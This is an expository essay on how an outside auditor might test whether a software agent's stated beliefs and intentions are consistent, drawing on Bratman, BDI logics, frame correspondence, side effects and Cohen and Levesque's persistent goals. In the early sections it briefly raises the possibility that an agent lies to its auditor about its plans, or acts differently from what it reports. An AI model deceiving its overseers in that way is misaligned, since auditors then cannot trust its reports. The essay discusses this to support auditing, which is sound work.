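# Testing from outside whether an AI agent's beliefs and intentions are consistent

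## Belief, intention and what an outside auditor can see

An agent's beliefs and intentions are consistent with each other when there is at least one way the world could go in which its beliefs are all true and it does everything it intends to do. For example, a software agent that handles a company's paperwork might tell an auditor that it intends to send a client a report by Friday. In a separate conversation about the company's systems, it tells the auditor that the mail server will be down until Monday. The agent seems to be planning on something that, by its own account, will not happen.

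Philosophers and computer scientists have worked on mismatches of this kind since the 1980s. The computer scientists became interested because some of them were building BDI agents, which people design or describe in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. The two fields have produced logics that let us work out quite precisely which combinations of belief and intention are incoherent. Researchers disagree more about whether someone outside an agent can tell that it has one of those combinations.

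The two answers about the report don't contradict each other on their own. Both could come true if the agent means to upload the report to the client's website or hand it to a courier. They conflict only if the agent also believes the report has to go out through the mail server. An auditor who hasn't asked about that belief may suspect an inconsistency but hasn't shown one.

If the agent confirms the further belief too, it may be incoherent, but the two transcripts would look the same under other explanations. The agent may be lying, with no plan to send anything, and say "Friday" because that is what the client wants to hear. It may have learned of the outage after the first conversation and dropped the plan. Or the answer may have been careless, and the agent would have said "next week" if the auditor had worded the question differently.

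### Intentions as partial plans

Explaining what is wrong with an incoherent agent requires some idea of what intentions are for. Most logics in this field start from the work of the philosopher Michael Bratman. In *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), he argued that an intention is a distinct state of mind rather than a bundle of desires and beliefs. A person can have conflicting desires without being irrational. For example, he can want to play basketball today and also want to finish a paper today, even though he knows there isn't time for both, but it would be irrational for him to intend to do both while knowing this.

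The difference comes from what intentions are for. Thinking takes time, and people have to coordinate their actions with one another's and with their own later actions, so they settle some things in advance. They usually settle only part of a plan. Bratman's example in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) is his own intention to fly home to San Francisco on a Sunday. He hasn't yet decided how to get to the airport, so the intention gives him a problem to solve. He could take the afternoon limousine, except that he also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon. That prior plan rules out the limousine before he compares any prices. He can then choose between a cab and a bus after the meeting by weighing speed against cost.

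An agent that intends something must work out how to achieve it, and it rules out options that don't fit with that intention. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), credit Bratman with identifying these two roles for intention and a third, which is that agents keep track of whether their intentions succeed. According to Wooldridge's lecture slides *An Introduction to Multiagent Systems*, one would expect an agent whose first attempt fails to try another way, other things being equal. Bratman's 1984 paper gives a similar example, a video-game player who keeps aiming at a target until he sees that he has hit it. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, summarize Bratman's view of intentions as partial plans that the agent has committed itself to carrying out.

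These roles are useful to an auditor because they affect behavior that the auditor can observe. An agent that intends to get the report out by Friday should look for a way to send it, refuse a job that would leave no time for it, and notice and respond if the message bounces. Bratman uses such signs to distinguish intending from merely expecting. A marathon runner may know that the race will wear down his sneakers, but he doesn't think about how to wear them down, which is one reason to say that he doesn't intend to.

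Bratman derives a demand he calls strong consistency from the role of plans in coordination. It should be possible to carry out the agent's whole plan while its beliefs are true. The report agent fails to meet this demand. A colleague who relied on its plan would tell the client to expect something on Friday, but the agent's beliefs imply that nothing will arrive.

Bratman treats consistency between intention and belief as a norm. He allows that someone could intend to do something while believing it won't happen, but says that such a person would be open to criticism. An auditor who hears an agent report this combination therefore can't conclude that one of the answers is false, since the agent may be irrational and both answers honest. The norm doesn't require an agent that intends to send the report to believe that it will succeed. This difference between believing one will fail and merely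 lacking the belief that one will succeed is called the asymmetry thesis.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes a rival view, held by Grice and Harman among others, that intending to do something includes believing that you will do it. If they are right, the report agent simply has two contradictory beliefs. Other philosophers, including Raz and Kolodny, think intentions are subject to no special consistency requirement, only to the ordinary reasons for and against doing things. Bratman first defended the requirement as useful, and his later *Rational Planning Agency* adds that it has to do with self-governance. An agent that plans on a delivery it doesn't expect is a bad agent to rely on whichever side is right, so the dispute matters less for the report than one might expect. It matters more when the agent is merely unsure of success, because Bratman allows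 an agent to intend something in that state and Grice's view does not.

Bratman's account also helps with the possibility that the agent has changed its mind. Intentions are supposed to be stable, because someone who reconsidered every plan at every piece of news would never get the benefit of planning. If I have decided to go to the theatre and the tickets cost a little more than I expected, it may be reasonable to go in without reconsidering. But Bratman holds that an agent who learns that its plan is impossible must reconsider it immediately. So if the agent stated its plan on Tuesday, heard about the outage on Wednesday and mentioned it on Thursday, the auditor has not shown an inconsistency. To show one, the auditor must establish that the agent held the plan and the belief about the outage at the same time. Even then, strong consistency does not determine which of the two the agent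 should give up. The agent could drop its plan for Friday, or it could find out that it was wrong about the server.

### Possible worlds

Logicians make the demand precise with possible worlds. A possible world here is one complete course of events, past and future, in every detail. An agent's beliefs rule out some worlds but are never detailed enough to leave just one. The many that remain are *accessible* to the agent through its beliefs and form a set, B. The worlds compatible with the agent's goals form a second set, G, and those compatible with its intentions form a third, I. All three sets depend on which world the agent is in and what time it is, so they can change from day to day.

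Rao and Georgeff then define three operators:

- BEL(p), "the agent believes that p", holds when p is true in every world in B.
- GOAL(p), "the agent has the goal that p", holds when p is true in every world in G.
- INTEND(p), "the agent intends that p", holds when p is true in every world in I.

A small diagram for the report agent has the present situation at the top and arrows running down to the worlds in each set:

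```
the agent's situation, Wednesday noon
   B ----> world 1: server back on Monday, report goes out Monday
   B ----> world 2: server back on Monday, report never goes out
 G,I ----> world 3: server works all week, report goes out Thursday
 G,I ----> world 4: server works all week, report goes out Friday
```

In worlds 1 and 2 the report doesn't go out by Friday, so the agent believes it won't. It eventually goes out in only one of them, so the agent has no belief about whether it ever will. In worlds 3 and 4 the report goes out by Friday, which is what the agent intends (and here also its goal). The day differs because the agent hasn't chosen one, which is how the model represents a partial plan. The agent is inconsistent because no world appears under both B and I, which means that no possible outcome fits both its beliefs and its plan.

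If the agent hears that the server might be working after all, we add world 3 to B. The agent no longer believes that the report will miss Friday, because the report goes out on time in world 3. It doesn't believe that the report will go out by Friday either, because in worlds 1 and 2 it doesn't. Not believing that p is different from believing that not p, and only the second conflicts with intending that p. If an auditor asks "Do you expect the report to go out by Friday?" and the agent answers "no", the auditor can't be sure which of the two it meant.

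(In Rao and Georgeff's own version a world is a branching tree. The branches within one tree are the choices open to the agent, and having several trees represents what the agent doesn't know. Sending on Thursday or on Friday could be two branches of the same tree, while the state of the server would divide one tree from another.)

The model idealises the agent in two ways, both of which *Individual and Collective Intentionality*, a set of course slides (Herzig and Lorini, 2009), lists among the standard principles. One is logical omniscience. Because the model defines belief as truth in all the worlds of a set, the agent believes every logical truth and everything that follows from its other beliefs. If it believes that the outage is real and that the report can only go by mail, then it also believes that the report will miss Friday. A real agent may have stored both facts without ever connecting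 them. The definition makes that agent just as incoherent as one that has drawn the conclusion and carries on regardless, though most people would say that it had overlooked something. The auditor can ask whether the report will arrive by Friday, but the question may itself prompt the agent to make the connection.

The other idealisation is introspection. If the agent believes something, it believes that it believes it, and if it doesn't, it believes that it doesn't. An honest agent of this sort never gives a wrong answer about its own mind. This assumption is harmless enough in a logic, but an auditor would like to find out whether it holds for a real agent.

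### What the auditor asks, and what there is to look at

Three questions about an agent are easily confused: whether the attitudes it states are consistent with one another, whether those attitudes actually guide what it does, and whether its beliefs are true. The logics of belief and intention, and the disputes about auditing, concern the first two. An agent can be coherent and still mistaken. For example, it might believe that the server is down, and therefore plan to send the report on Monday, when the server is running perfectly. The auditor could not learn whether the agent's plans fit its beliefs by looking up the server's status.

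An agent's statements can also be consistent without guiding what it does. For example, it might tell everyone that the server is down and the report will go out on Monday, then quietly mail it on Wednesday. Or it might say that it will send the report by Friday and that the server is down until Monday, but act all week like an agent that expects to send it on Monday. In that case, the fault may lie in how it reports its plans rather than in the plans themselves. Researchers use the term *elicited belief* for what an agent reports when asked, which may differ from what it acts on.

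We assume here that an outsider can check mental states to some extent, though some philosophers hold that these states are private and can't be checked from outside at all. An auditor may have up to three things to work with.

A record of acts shows whether the agent drafted the report, looked for another route or tried again after a failure. An auditor can use Bratman's roles to decide what to look for, but can't always infer an intention from an act. In one of Bratman's examples, a player plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. The games are linked so that he can't hit both, and he knows it. Each target is hard to hit, so trying for both is a sensible way to hit one. If trying to hit a target meant intending to hit it, he would have two intentions that he knows to be incompatible, and he would be irrational. He plainly isn't, so Bratman concludes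 that he intends something weaker, perhaps just to try for each. An auditor who inferred an intention from every attempt would wrongly judge this player incoherent, and would make the same mistake about an agent that prepared two deliveries that couldn't both go ahead, in the hope that one would work.

The auditor's second resource is the agent's answers to questions. A person may remember an earlier answer and adjust the next one to match, but with many software agents the auditor can ask each question in a fresh conversation, where the other question never came up. Repeating a question in several fresh conversations also gives some idea of how careless the answers are, since an answer that keeps changing is weak evidence of a settled plan. Repetition helps less against a lie, which the agent may repeat every time. If the agent's plan to send the report existed only in the text of an earlier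 conversation, a fresh one starts without the plan. The auditor therefore has to give each conversation the same history up to the moment of the question, which also addresses the worry that the agent changed its mind between questions.

An auditor who sees only an agent's acts and answers has black-box access, meaning access to its inputs and outputs but not to what happens between them. The third resource is the inside of the agent, its program or its weights, and how useful that is depends on the agent's design. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that keeps its beliefs in one database and its intentions in another, with each intention stored as an action paired with a time. An auditor could find the intention "send report, Friday" and the belief "server down until Monday" in these databases without asking the agent anything. A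 neural network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, come with no such databases, so an auditor who has the weights still has to work out which of them, if any, amount to a plan to send a report.

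## How conditions on possible worlds match principles linking belief and intention

The agent that plans to send its report by Friday, while believing that nothing can go out before Monday, is inconsistent because no world belongs to both B and I. This explanation covers only one agent on one Wednesday. A principle for every agent and every subject has to separate which worlds an agent can access from what happens in those worlds. The diagram of the agent's worlds combined the two.

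A *frame* is a set of worlds in which each world w comes with a set B(w), the worlds compatible with what the agent believes at w, and a set I(w), the worlds compatible with what it intends at w. (A logic with goals adds G(w).) A *valuation* makes each basic sentence, such as "the report goes out by Friday", true or false at each world. A frame with a valuation is a *model*, which also determines whether each longer sentence is true at each world. With ¬ for "not" and → for "if ... then", INTEND p → ¬BEL ¬p is true at w unless p is true throughout I(w) and false throughout B(w).

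A sentence is *valid on a frame* when it is true at every world of the frame under every valuation. A principle *corresponds* to a condition on frames when it is valid on exactly the frames that meet the condition. To prove correspondence, one shows that the principle is valid on every frame that meets the condition, and that each frame that fails the condition has a valuation that makes the principle false at some world. *Modal context restriction for multiagent BDI logics* (Dziubiński, 2021) uses this method for TeamLog, a logic of teamwork by Dunin-Kęplicz and Verbrugge.

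### The standard logic of belief

Most of these logics treat belief alike, with a system called KD45 after its axioms. K is BEL(p → q) → (BEL p → BEL q). It holds on every frame, so it needs no condition, and it is one source of the logical omniscience mentioned earlier. Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015), in *BDI Logics*, match the other three with conditions on B:

- D, BEL p → ¬BEL ¬p: B(w) is never empty (*seriality*). Every sentence is true throughout an empty set, so an agent with an empty B(w) would believe both p and ¬p.
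- 4, BEL p → BEL BEL p: if v is in B(w) and u is in B(v), then u is in B(w) (*transitivity*).
- 5, ¬BEL p → BEL ¬BEL p: if u and v are both in B(w), then u is in B(v) (the *Euclidean* property).

Transitivity and the Euclidean property together mean that B(v) and B(w) are the same set whenever v is in B(w). In every world the agent considers possible, it has the beliefs it actually has, so it is never wrong about them. It can still be wrong about the server, because none of the conditions requires w itself to be in B(w).

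For intentions, Rao and Georgeff adopt only the axioms K and D. D requires I(w) to be nonempty, so no agent in their logic intends both p and ¬p. So far, no condition connects I with B.

### When belief and intention share a world

The principle INTEND p → ¬BEL ¬p rules out an agent that intends something while believing it won't happen. It corresponds to the condition that, for every world w, B(w) and I(w) share at least one world.

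Suppose that B(w) and I(w) share a world, and that the agent intends p at w. Then p is true at every world in I(w), including the shared one. That world is also in B(w), so ¬p isn't true at every world in B(w), and the agent doesn't believe ¬p. The argument holds for any valuation, so the principle is valid on every frame that meets the condition.

For the other half, suppose a frame has a world w where B(w) and I(w) share no worlds, and let p be true at exactly the worlds in I(w). Then the agent intends p at w. Since no world in B(w) is in I(w), p is false throughout B(w), so the agent believes ¬p at w. The principle is therefore false at w and not valid on this frame.

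The p in that second half amounts to "my whole plan gets carried out". If B and I have no world in common, the agent intends p and believes it to be false, even when each item on its list of plans looks achievable on its own.

The condition also makes the two D axioms unnecessary, since two sets can't share a world if one of them is empty. *Taming the Complexity of Linear Time BDI Logics* (Bulling and Hindriks, 2011) imposes the same condition on beliefs and desires and calls it weak realism. Meyer and colleagues credit Sadek with a version for beliefs and preferences.

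The definition of validity needs to cover every valuation, because under a single valuation the principle can hold even when B and I don't overlap. Suppose a frame has two worlds, a and b, and B is {a} and I is {b} whichever world the agent is in. If a valuation makes the same basic sentences true at a and b, the agent intends exactly what it believes, and INTEND p → ¬BEL ¬p is true for every p the language can express. The principle fails only under a valuation that makes some basic sentence true at one world and false at the other. An agent's statements can therefore show that its B and I don't overlap, as when it intends p and believes ¬p, but they can never show that the two do overlap. An auditor can at most ask whether some frame with an overlap would fit the statements, and that question can be answered.

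### Four more principles

The same method settles four other principles that people have proposed. In the table, ⊆ means "is included in".

| Principle | Condition, for every w | Why the condition is enough | If it fails, a valuation that breaks the principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEL p → INTEND p | I(w) ⊆ B(w) | If p is true throughout B(w), it is true throughout any set inside B(w). | Some u is in I(w) but not in B(w). Make p true exactly in B(w). The agent believes p but doesn't intend it, because p is false at u. |
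| INTEND p → BEL p | B(w) ⊆ I(w) | If p is true throughout I(w), it is true throughout any set inside I(w). | Some u is in B(w) but not in I(w). Make p true exactly in I(w). The agent intends p but doesn't believe it. |
| INTEND p → BEL INTEND p | I(v) ⊆ I(w) for every v in B(w) | If p is true throughout I(w), it is true throughout each I(v), so the agent intends p at each v in B(w). | For some v in B(w), some u is in I(v) but not in I(w). Make p true exactly in I(w). The agent intends p at w but not at v. |
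| ¬INTEND p → BEL ¬INTEND p | I(w) ⊆ I(v) for every v in B(w) | If p is false at some u in I(w), that u is in each I(v), so the agent doesn't intend p at any v in B(w). | For some v in B(w), some u is in I(w) but not in I(v). Make p true exactly in I(v). The agent intends p at v but not at w. |

If an agent believes everything it intends, then B lies inside I, which is the opposite of what most people expect. This is because each extra belief rules out more worlds, so an agent with more beliefs has a smaller B. TeamLog has the same reversal between goals and intentions. Dziubiński matches its axiom that agents have all their intentions as goals with the condition G ⊆ I.

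Requiring one of the sets B and I to contain the other is stronger than requiring them to share a world, because if the contained set isn't empty, every world in it belongs to both. A logician who wants only consistency can therefore require just a shared world. A logic can also omit that requirement. The core of TeamLog requires agents to know their own intentions but has no axiom that ties intentions to what agents expect to happen, so it allows an agent to intend p while believing ¬p. That pair of statements would fail a consistency test in a logic that requires a shared world, but pass in TeamLog.

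The two introspection principles are easy to mix up. Rao and Georgeff adopt INTEND p → BEL INTEND p, but the condition they pair with it, as they explain it with an example, requires every world in I(w) to be in I(v) too. In the table, that condition matches ¬INTEND p → BEL ¬INTEND p. Suppose that v is in B(w), that I(w) is {a} and I(v) is {a, b}, and that p is true only at a. The condition holds, but INTEND p → BEL INTEND p fails at w, because the agent intends p at w but not at v, which it considers possible.

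When an agent sincerely says "I intend to send the report", it expresses a belief about its own intention, BEL INTEND p. To conclude INTEND p from this, an auditor needs the principle ¬INTEND p → BEL ¬INTEND p. Under that principle, if the agent didn't intend to send the report, it would believe that it didn't, and since its beliefs are consistent it couldn't also believe that it did. The principle INTEND p → BEL INTEND p isn't enough, because it guarantees only that the agent is aware of the intentions it has. Meyer and colleagues find both principles natural, though they point out that Cohen and Levesque assumed neither.

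### The asymmetry thesis

Under Bratman's asymmetry thesis, it is irrational to intend p while believing ¬p (an *intention–belief inconsistency*), but not to intend p without believing p (an *intention–belief incompleteness*). In formal terms, INTEND p → ¬BEL ¬p should be valid and INTEND p → BEL p should not. Someone who accepts the thesis therefore wants B and I to share a world and doesn't want B to lie inside I. (The frames describe rational agents, and an actual agent can still break the principle.)

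The thesis leaves the other rows of the table open. Introspection is a separate idealisation, and BEL p → INTEND p seems a bad principle for other reasons. Rao and Georgeff point out that someone who believes that the sun will rise, or that the earth is round, needn't have that as a goal or intention. Cohen and Levesque did accept the corresponding principle for goals, which they called realism.

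Philosophers who agree with Grice and Harman that intending involves believing accept INTEND p → BEL p and so put B inside I. Clark, in *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, defends a weak form of this view, on which anyone who intends to do something believes that he will do it, but the intention isn't the belief itself. Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Intending is Believing*, go further, arguing that to intend to do something just is to believe, on the basis of practical reasoning, that you will do it. Because they identify intentions only with beliefs reached in that way, they aren't committed to BEL p → INTEND p. *Intention as Belief* (2021) makes the still stronger claim that, in the fundamental case, intending to do a thing, believing that you will do it and its being true that you will do it are all the same.

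*Belief, Intention, Intentional Action, and the Simple View*, a set of notes on Bratman, gives two arguments that intending involves believing. One is that people may criticise you for intentions that can't all succeed if your beliefs are true, but not for desires like that. If intending involves believing, this is simply because such intentions give you contradictory beliefs. Suppose INTEND p → BEL p is valid on the frames, and an agent intends p while believing ¬p. Then it believes both p and ¬p, which axiom D already forbids, so no separate rule about intentions and beliefs is needed. This explanation is attractive, but it doesn't show that Bratman is wrong, because he can explain the same criticism by the role of plans in coordination.

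The other argument comes from Grice. A man says he intends to go to a party tomorrow night. His friend replies that she will see him there, and he says that he may not go. His reply is odd, but perhaps only because people announce their intentions partly so that others can plan around them. If so, it was misleading not to mention his doubt at first, whether or not intending to do something involves believing that one will do it.

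### A noisy printer

A model with three worlds illustrates the differences. Suppose the report agent can now send its report only on paper, by courier, and the office printer is very loud. The agent isn't sure the courier will come, and it will print the report only if he does.

```
world 1:  report sent,      office noisy     in B
world 2:  report sent,      office quiet     not in B
world 3:  report not sent,  office quiet     in B
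```

B is {1, 3} at every world, and I will also be the same at every world, so the conditions for KD45 and for introspection of intentions all hold. The agent believes that if the report goes out, the office will be noisy, but it has no belief about whether the report will go out.

Let I be {1, 2}. The report goes out in both worlds, so the agent intends to send it. The agent considers world 1 possible, so its beliefs and intentions are consistent. They are incomplete, though, because it also considers world 3 possible, where the report doesn't go out, and so doesn't believe that it will succeed. The agent doesn't intend the noise, because the office is quiet in world 2. I can include world 2 even though the agent considers it impossible, because I represents what the plan requires, and sending the report doesn't require the printer to make noise.

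If I is {1}, the agent is still consistent, but it intends the noise as well as the delivery. Bratman's roles for intention suggest that if the printer ran silently, such an agent would treat that as a failure and look for another way to make noise.

If I is {2}, the agent intends to send the report while the office is quiet, which it believes to be impossible. B and I share no world, so the agent is inconsistent. Yet neither half of its plan conflicts with its beliefs on its own. It intends to send the report, and it doesn't believe that the report won't go out. It intends the office to be quiet, and it doesn't believe that the office will be noisy, since the office is quiet in world 3. The conflict appears only when p is "the report is sent and the office is quiet". An auditor who compared each intention separately with the agent's beliefs would miss the inconsistency.

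Someone who thinks that intending involves believing would reject all three versions of I, because none of them contains all of B. World 3 is in B, so it would have to be in I too, and then the agent wouldn't intend to send the report. On this view, an agent this unsure of its courier can only hope or try to send it.

### Side effects

The difference between {1, 2} and {1} is an instance of the side-effect problem. The standard example is a dentist's patient who intends to have a tooth filled and believes that it will hurt. She doesn't intend the pain, and a logic of intention shouldn't imply that she does. Herzig and Lorini therefore list the inference from INTEND p and BEL(p → q) to INTEND q among the unwanted inferences.

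Whether a logic permits the inference depends on how it secures consistency. If I must lie inside B, the inference is unavoidable. The agent's belief that sending brings noise becomes an intention that sending bring noise, and by K, this and the intention to send imply an intention to make noise. In the model, {1} is the only non-empty I inside {1, 3} in which the report always goes out. If I need only share a world with B, it can also contain world 2, and the inference fails. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics*, make the more general point that whether a logic can handle side effects depends on how it formalises the asymmetry thesis. They judge that Cohen and Levesque's logic captures some aspects of the thesis but doesn't avoid every side effect, and that their own earlier logic avoids them all but captures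 only a weak form of the thesis. Their earlier logic lets an agent have goal worlds that match none of its belief worlds, which is much the same device as world 2.

Suppose an agent says that it intends to print the report, that printing will be noisy, and that it doesn't intend the noise. These statements are consistent under the shared-world condition but not under I ⊆ B, so an auditor who adopted I ⊆ B would find fault with every agent that foresaw a side effect and said it didn't intend it.

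Even with a shared world, an agent that intends p also intends any q that follows from p by logic alone, because q is true in every world where p is true. Khaitovich and Özgün (2025), in *Hyperintensional Intention*, think this is still too strong, for two reasons. The agent may not know that q follows. For example, someone who has never heard of cysteine can intend to keep a vegan diet without intending to avoid cysteine. The agent may also know that q follows but have no control over q.

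They apply the point about control even to equivalent sentences. In one of their examples, a citizen intends to pay her taxes in a kingdom where the monarch always spends tax money on ceremonies. She knows that she pays her taxes if and only if they fund ceremonies, but she doesn't intend to fund ceremonies. I don't think this case is a serious problem for the shared-world condition, because the equivalence depends on the monarch's habits, and her I can include a world in which he changes them. Their other case is harder for the condition. A patient accepts a treatment that gives him a 50% chance of keeping his teeth. He intends to have a 50% chance of keeping them, but apparently doesn't intend to have a 50% chance of losing them, and there is no possible world in which he has one chance without the other.

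Any logic that defines intention purely by truth in a set of worlds gives the same result for both descriptions of the patient's plan. To avoid this, Khaitovich and Özgün also require that what the agent intends bear on the question it is trying to decide, and they distinguish questions by topic as well as by the worlds that answer them. Meyer and colleagues describe another approach, by Su and others, that replaces accessible worlds with a looser structure. It keeps preferences consistent with beliefs and blocks side effects, but an agent that prefers "p and q" no longer has to prefer both p and q individually. That is a large loss if one wants to exclude only side effects that the agent merely believes will follow, since the three-world model excludes those with ordinary accessible worlds.

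### Testing a list of statements

An auditor has no access to frames and has to work from sentences such as "I intend to send the report" and "I don't expect the courier to come". The auditor can ask whether a list of such sentences is *satisfiable*, meaning that some frame of the chosen kind, with some valuation, has a world where every sentence on the list is true. If the list isn't satisfiable, no agent that meets the chosen conditions could have all the attitudes on it at once.

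When the statements are simple ones about the world, with no attitudes about attitudes, the test under the shared-world condition reduces to ordinary propositional logic:

1. Collect everything that the agent says it believes and everything that it says it intends. There must be a possible situation in which all of it is true together.
2. For each p that the agent says it does *not* believe, there must be a situation in which all its stated beliefs are true and p is false.
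3. For each p that the agent says it does *not* intend, there must be a situation in which all its stated intentions are true and p is false.

A list that fails any of these checks is unsatisfiable, because B and I would lack a world they need. If the list passes, the situations found by the checks make up a model. The situation from step 1 goes in both B and I, those from step 2 go in B, and those from step 3 go in I. Neither B nor I changes from world to world.

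Suppose the printer agent says that it intends to send the report, that sending it will cause noise, that it doesn't intend the noise, and that it has no settled belief that the report will go out. Step 1 gives a situation in which the report is sent and the office is noisy (world 1 of the model). Step 2 gives one in which the report isn't sent (world 3), and step 3 gives one in which it is sent quietly (world 2).

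For the original report agent, whose mail server is broken, the list fails step 1 only when it includes "while the server is down, no report can go out" along with the plan and the outage. If the agent takes back any one of these three statements, the list passes again. A list that passes could still fail if it included another belief that the auditor didn't ask about.

Bulling and Hindriks give a *tableau* procedure for richer languages, including sentences about time. It breaks sentences into their parts and builds up possible situations until it either finds a model or reaches a contradiction on every branch. To enforce weak realism, they add ¬BEL ¬p to the list for each desire p that appears. As printed, this rule takes the desires one at a time, so it would pass the agent that wants to send its report, wants a quiet office and believes that sending brings noise. That agent considers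 each outcome possible, but not both together. Applying the rule to the conjunction of everything the agent wants as well would expose the contradiction.

Whether an auditor can trust such a procedure depends on how it relates to the frames, which involves three properties that are easily confused. *Correspondence* relates a single principle to the frames on which it is valid, while *soundness* and *completeness* concern a whole system of axioms and rules of proof. If a system is sound for a class of frames, everything it proves is valid on all of them, so a contradiction derived from an agent's statements rules out every agent of that kind. If the system is complete, it proves everything that is valid on all of them, so a list of statements from which no contradiction can be derived has a model.

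A system isn't always complete just because each of its axioms corresponds to a known condition. But Sahlqvist's theorem guarantees both correspondence and completeness for principles of certain simple shapes, including all those in the table and INTEND p → ¬BEL ¬p. Herzig and Lorini use it to prove the completeness of their own logic of belief and choice. Rao and Georgeff left completeness aside in the paper that introduced their BDI logic. *Decision procedures for BDI logics* later gave sound and complete axioms for a family of such logics, along with tableau tests.

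How long the test can take depends mostly on how deeply the attitudes are nested. Testing propositional sentences for satisfiability is NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution is quick to check but no one knows a method that is fast on every list. According to the results that Bulling and Hindriks collect, testing a single agent's KD45 beliefs is no harder. With several agents, who can have beliefs about one another's beliefs, the problem is PSPACE-complete, a class that computer scientists think is harder. Testing intentions is PSPACE-complete even for one agent, because intentions about intentions don't reduce to simpler ones as beliefs about beliefs do. If nesting has a fixed limit, the problem is in NP again. Adding realism or weak realism doesn't make it harder.

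Limiting how deeply beliefs and intentions can be nested rules out few audit questions, since few go beyond "do you believe that you intend this?" Bulling and Hindriks also cite evidence that people can't follow more than about three levels of nesting themselves. Nested temporal expressions cause more difficulty. Their problem stays in NP if expressions such as "eventually" never occur inside one another, but becomes PSPACE-complete once they are nested two deep, as in "it will eventually be true that the server always works".

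Satisfiability is harder to check for groups. A *common belief* is one that everyone in the group has, that everyone believes everyone has, and so on without end. Mutual intentions have the same structure. Dziubiński reports that once a logic includes these attitudes, satisfiability is EXPTIME-hard, even with nesting limited to two levels. In the worst case, the time needed grows exponentially with the length of the list. He brings the problem back down to NP by combining a limit on nesting with restrictions on which attitudes may appear inside which others.

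## Cohen and Levesque: intention as a goal the agent persists in

Cohen and Levesque's 1990 theory defines intentions in terms of beliefs and goals, rather than taking the set I as given and specifying only how it fits with B. In their definition, an intention is a goal that the agent keeps until it has one of a few specified reasons to drop it. This is useful to an auditor because an outsider can sometimes see an agent give up a plan, and the definition specifies what the agent must believe when it does.

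### Time lines, beliefs and goals

Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, a thesis that restates the theory and then revises it, gives the formal language in full. A world is a time line, an endless sequence of events with one event at each tick of a clock. Sentences are true or false at a given time on a given line. The notation below leaves out the agent's name:

- ◇p: p is true now or will be true at some later time.
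- □p: p is true now and always will be.
- LATER p: p is false now but will be true at some later time.
- HAPPENS a: action a comes next.
- DONE a: action a has just finished.
- a; b: a and then b.
- p?: a test that takes no time and succeeds only if p is true.
- BEFORE(p, q): if q ever becomes true, p becomes true no later than q does.

BEL and GOAL are the only basic attitudes. As before, BEL p means that p is true throughout B, and GOAL p means that p is true throughout G, but the members of B and G are now whole time lines. Belief obeys KD45. For goals, the theory requires only that G is never empty.

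The *realism* condition requires every world in G to be in B as well, so an agent chooses only among courses of events that it thinks possible. No frame that meets this condition can contain the agent that plans to send its report by Friday while believing that nothing can go out before Monday, because all its goal worlds would lie outside B. An agent can still doubt that it will succeed, because B may contain worlds that aren't in G.

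A drawback of realism is that the agent has as a goal everything it believes to be inevitable, because if p is true throughout B, it is true throughout the smaller set G. The report agent believes that the mail server will stay down until Monday, so it has the goal that the server stay down until Monday. This sounds absurd if a goal is something the agent wants, but less so if GOAL p only means that p holds in every future the agent has settled on, which is why some later authors write CHOOSE instead of GOAL. The new name doesn't change the logic. If an auditor asked the agent whether the outage was one of its goals, the agent would say no, and the auditor shouldn't count that answer as a fault.

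### From goals to intentions

The first step is to pick out the goals that the agent still has to achieve. An *achievement goal* is

A-GOAL p = BEL ¬p ∧ GOAL LATER p

An agent has an achievement goal that p if it believes p is false now and p becomes true later in every future it has chosen. This definition excludes some inevitable facts, such as the outage, which has already begun, but not all of them. An hour before dawn, an agent believes that the sun isn't up yet but will be, so by realism it has an achievement goal that the sun be up.

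The second step adds commitment. A *persistent goal* is

P-GOAL p = A-GOAL p ∧ BEFORE(BEL p ∨ BEL □¬p, ¬GOAL LATER p)

The agent has p as an achievement goal and won't drop the goal until it believes either that p is true or that p will never be true.

Intending to do an action a is then a persistent goal about the agent's own behavior:

INTEND a = P-GOAL DONE((BEL HAPPENS a)?; a)

The agent is committed to having done a immediately after believing that it was about to do a. The belief requirement excludes cases where the agent does a without realizing it. If the report agent runs a clean-up script that happens to mail the report, it hasn't fulfilled its intention to mail it.

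Intending a state of affairs p takes a longer formula, because the agent may not yet know how it will bring p about:

INTEND p = P-GOAL ∃e DONE([BEL ∃e′ HAPPENS(e′; p?) ∧ ¬GOAL ¬HAPPENS(e; p?)]?; e; p?)

Here e and e′ are the agent's own actions. The agent is committed to having done some action e after which p was true. Just before doing e, it must have believed that it was about to do some action e′ that would lead to p, and its goals must not have ruled out e leading to p. It doesn't have to know in advance which action will work, so the definition allows for Bratman's partial plans.

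The clause about e deals with a case from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. A man intends to kill his uncle. Driving to the uncle's house, he is so agitated by his plan that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. The man believed he was about to do something that would kill his uncle. But he hadn't chosen any future in which he did it by hitting a stranger with his car, so what he did wasn't what he intended.

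Herzig and Lorini object that the definition is still too weak, because it requires only that p be true after the agent's action, not that the action cause p. Someone who expects to finish breakfast just before sunrise, and does, can meet the definition for intending the sunrise. They also report Sadek's objection that the definition is too strong, because an agent may intend that something happen and get someone else to do it, as the report agent might ask a colleague to send the report.

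### When the agent may give up

Suppose the agent has a persistent goal that the client receive the report. According to the definition, it can drop the goal only if it believes that the client has the report or believes that the client never will. The belief needn't be true, so an agent that stops trying because it misread a delivery notice hasn't broken its commitment.

Realism turns these permissions into requirements. If the agent believes p, then p is true throughout G, so the agent can't have the goal that p be false now and true later. If it believes that p will never be true, that also holds throughout G, so it can't have the goal that p come true. The agent therefore drops a persistent goal exactly when it comes to hold one of these two beliefs.

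This is too rigid for most plans, and Cohen and Levesque call it fanatical. If the client cancels the order, the agent should stop, even though the report hasn't arrived and still could. The theory also lets an agent adopt an intention relative to a background belief or another of its goals. A *relativised* persistent goal has a condition q attached, such as "the client wants the report", and the agent may also drop the goal once it believes q is false. Realism doesn't require this, since an agent can carry on with a task after the reason for it has gone.

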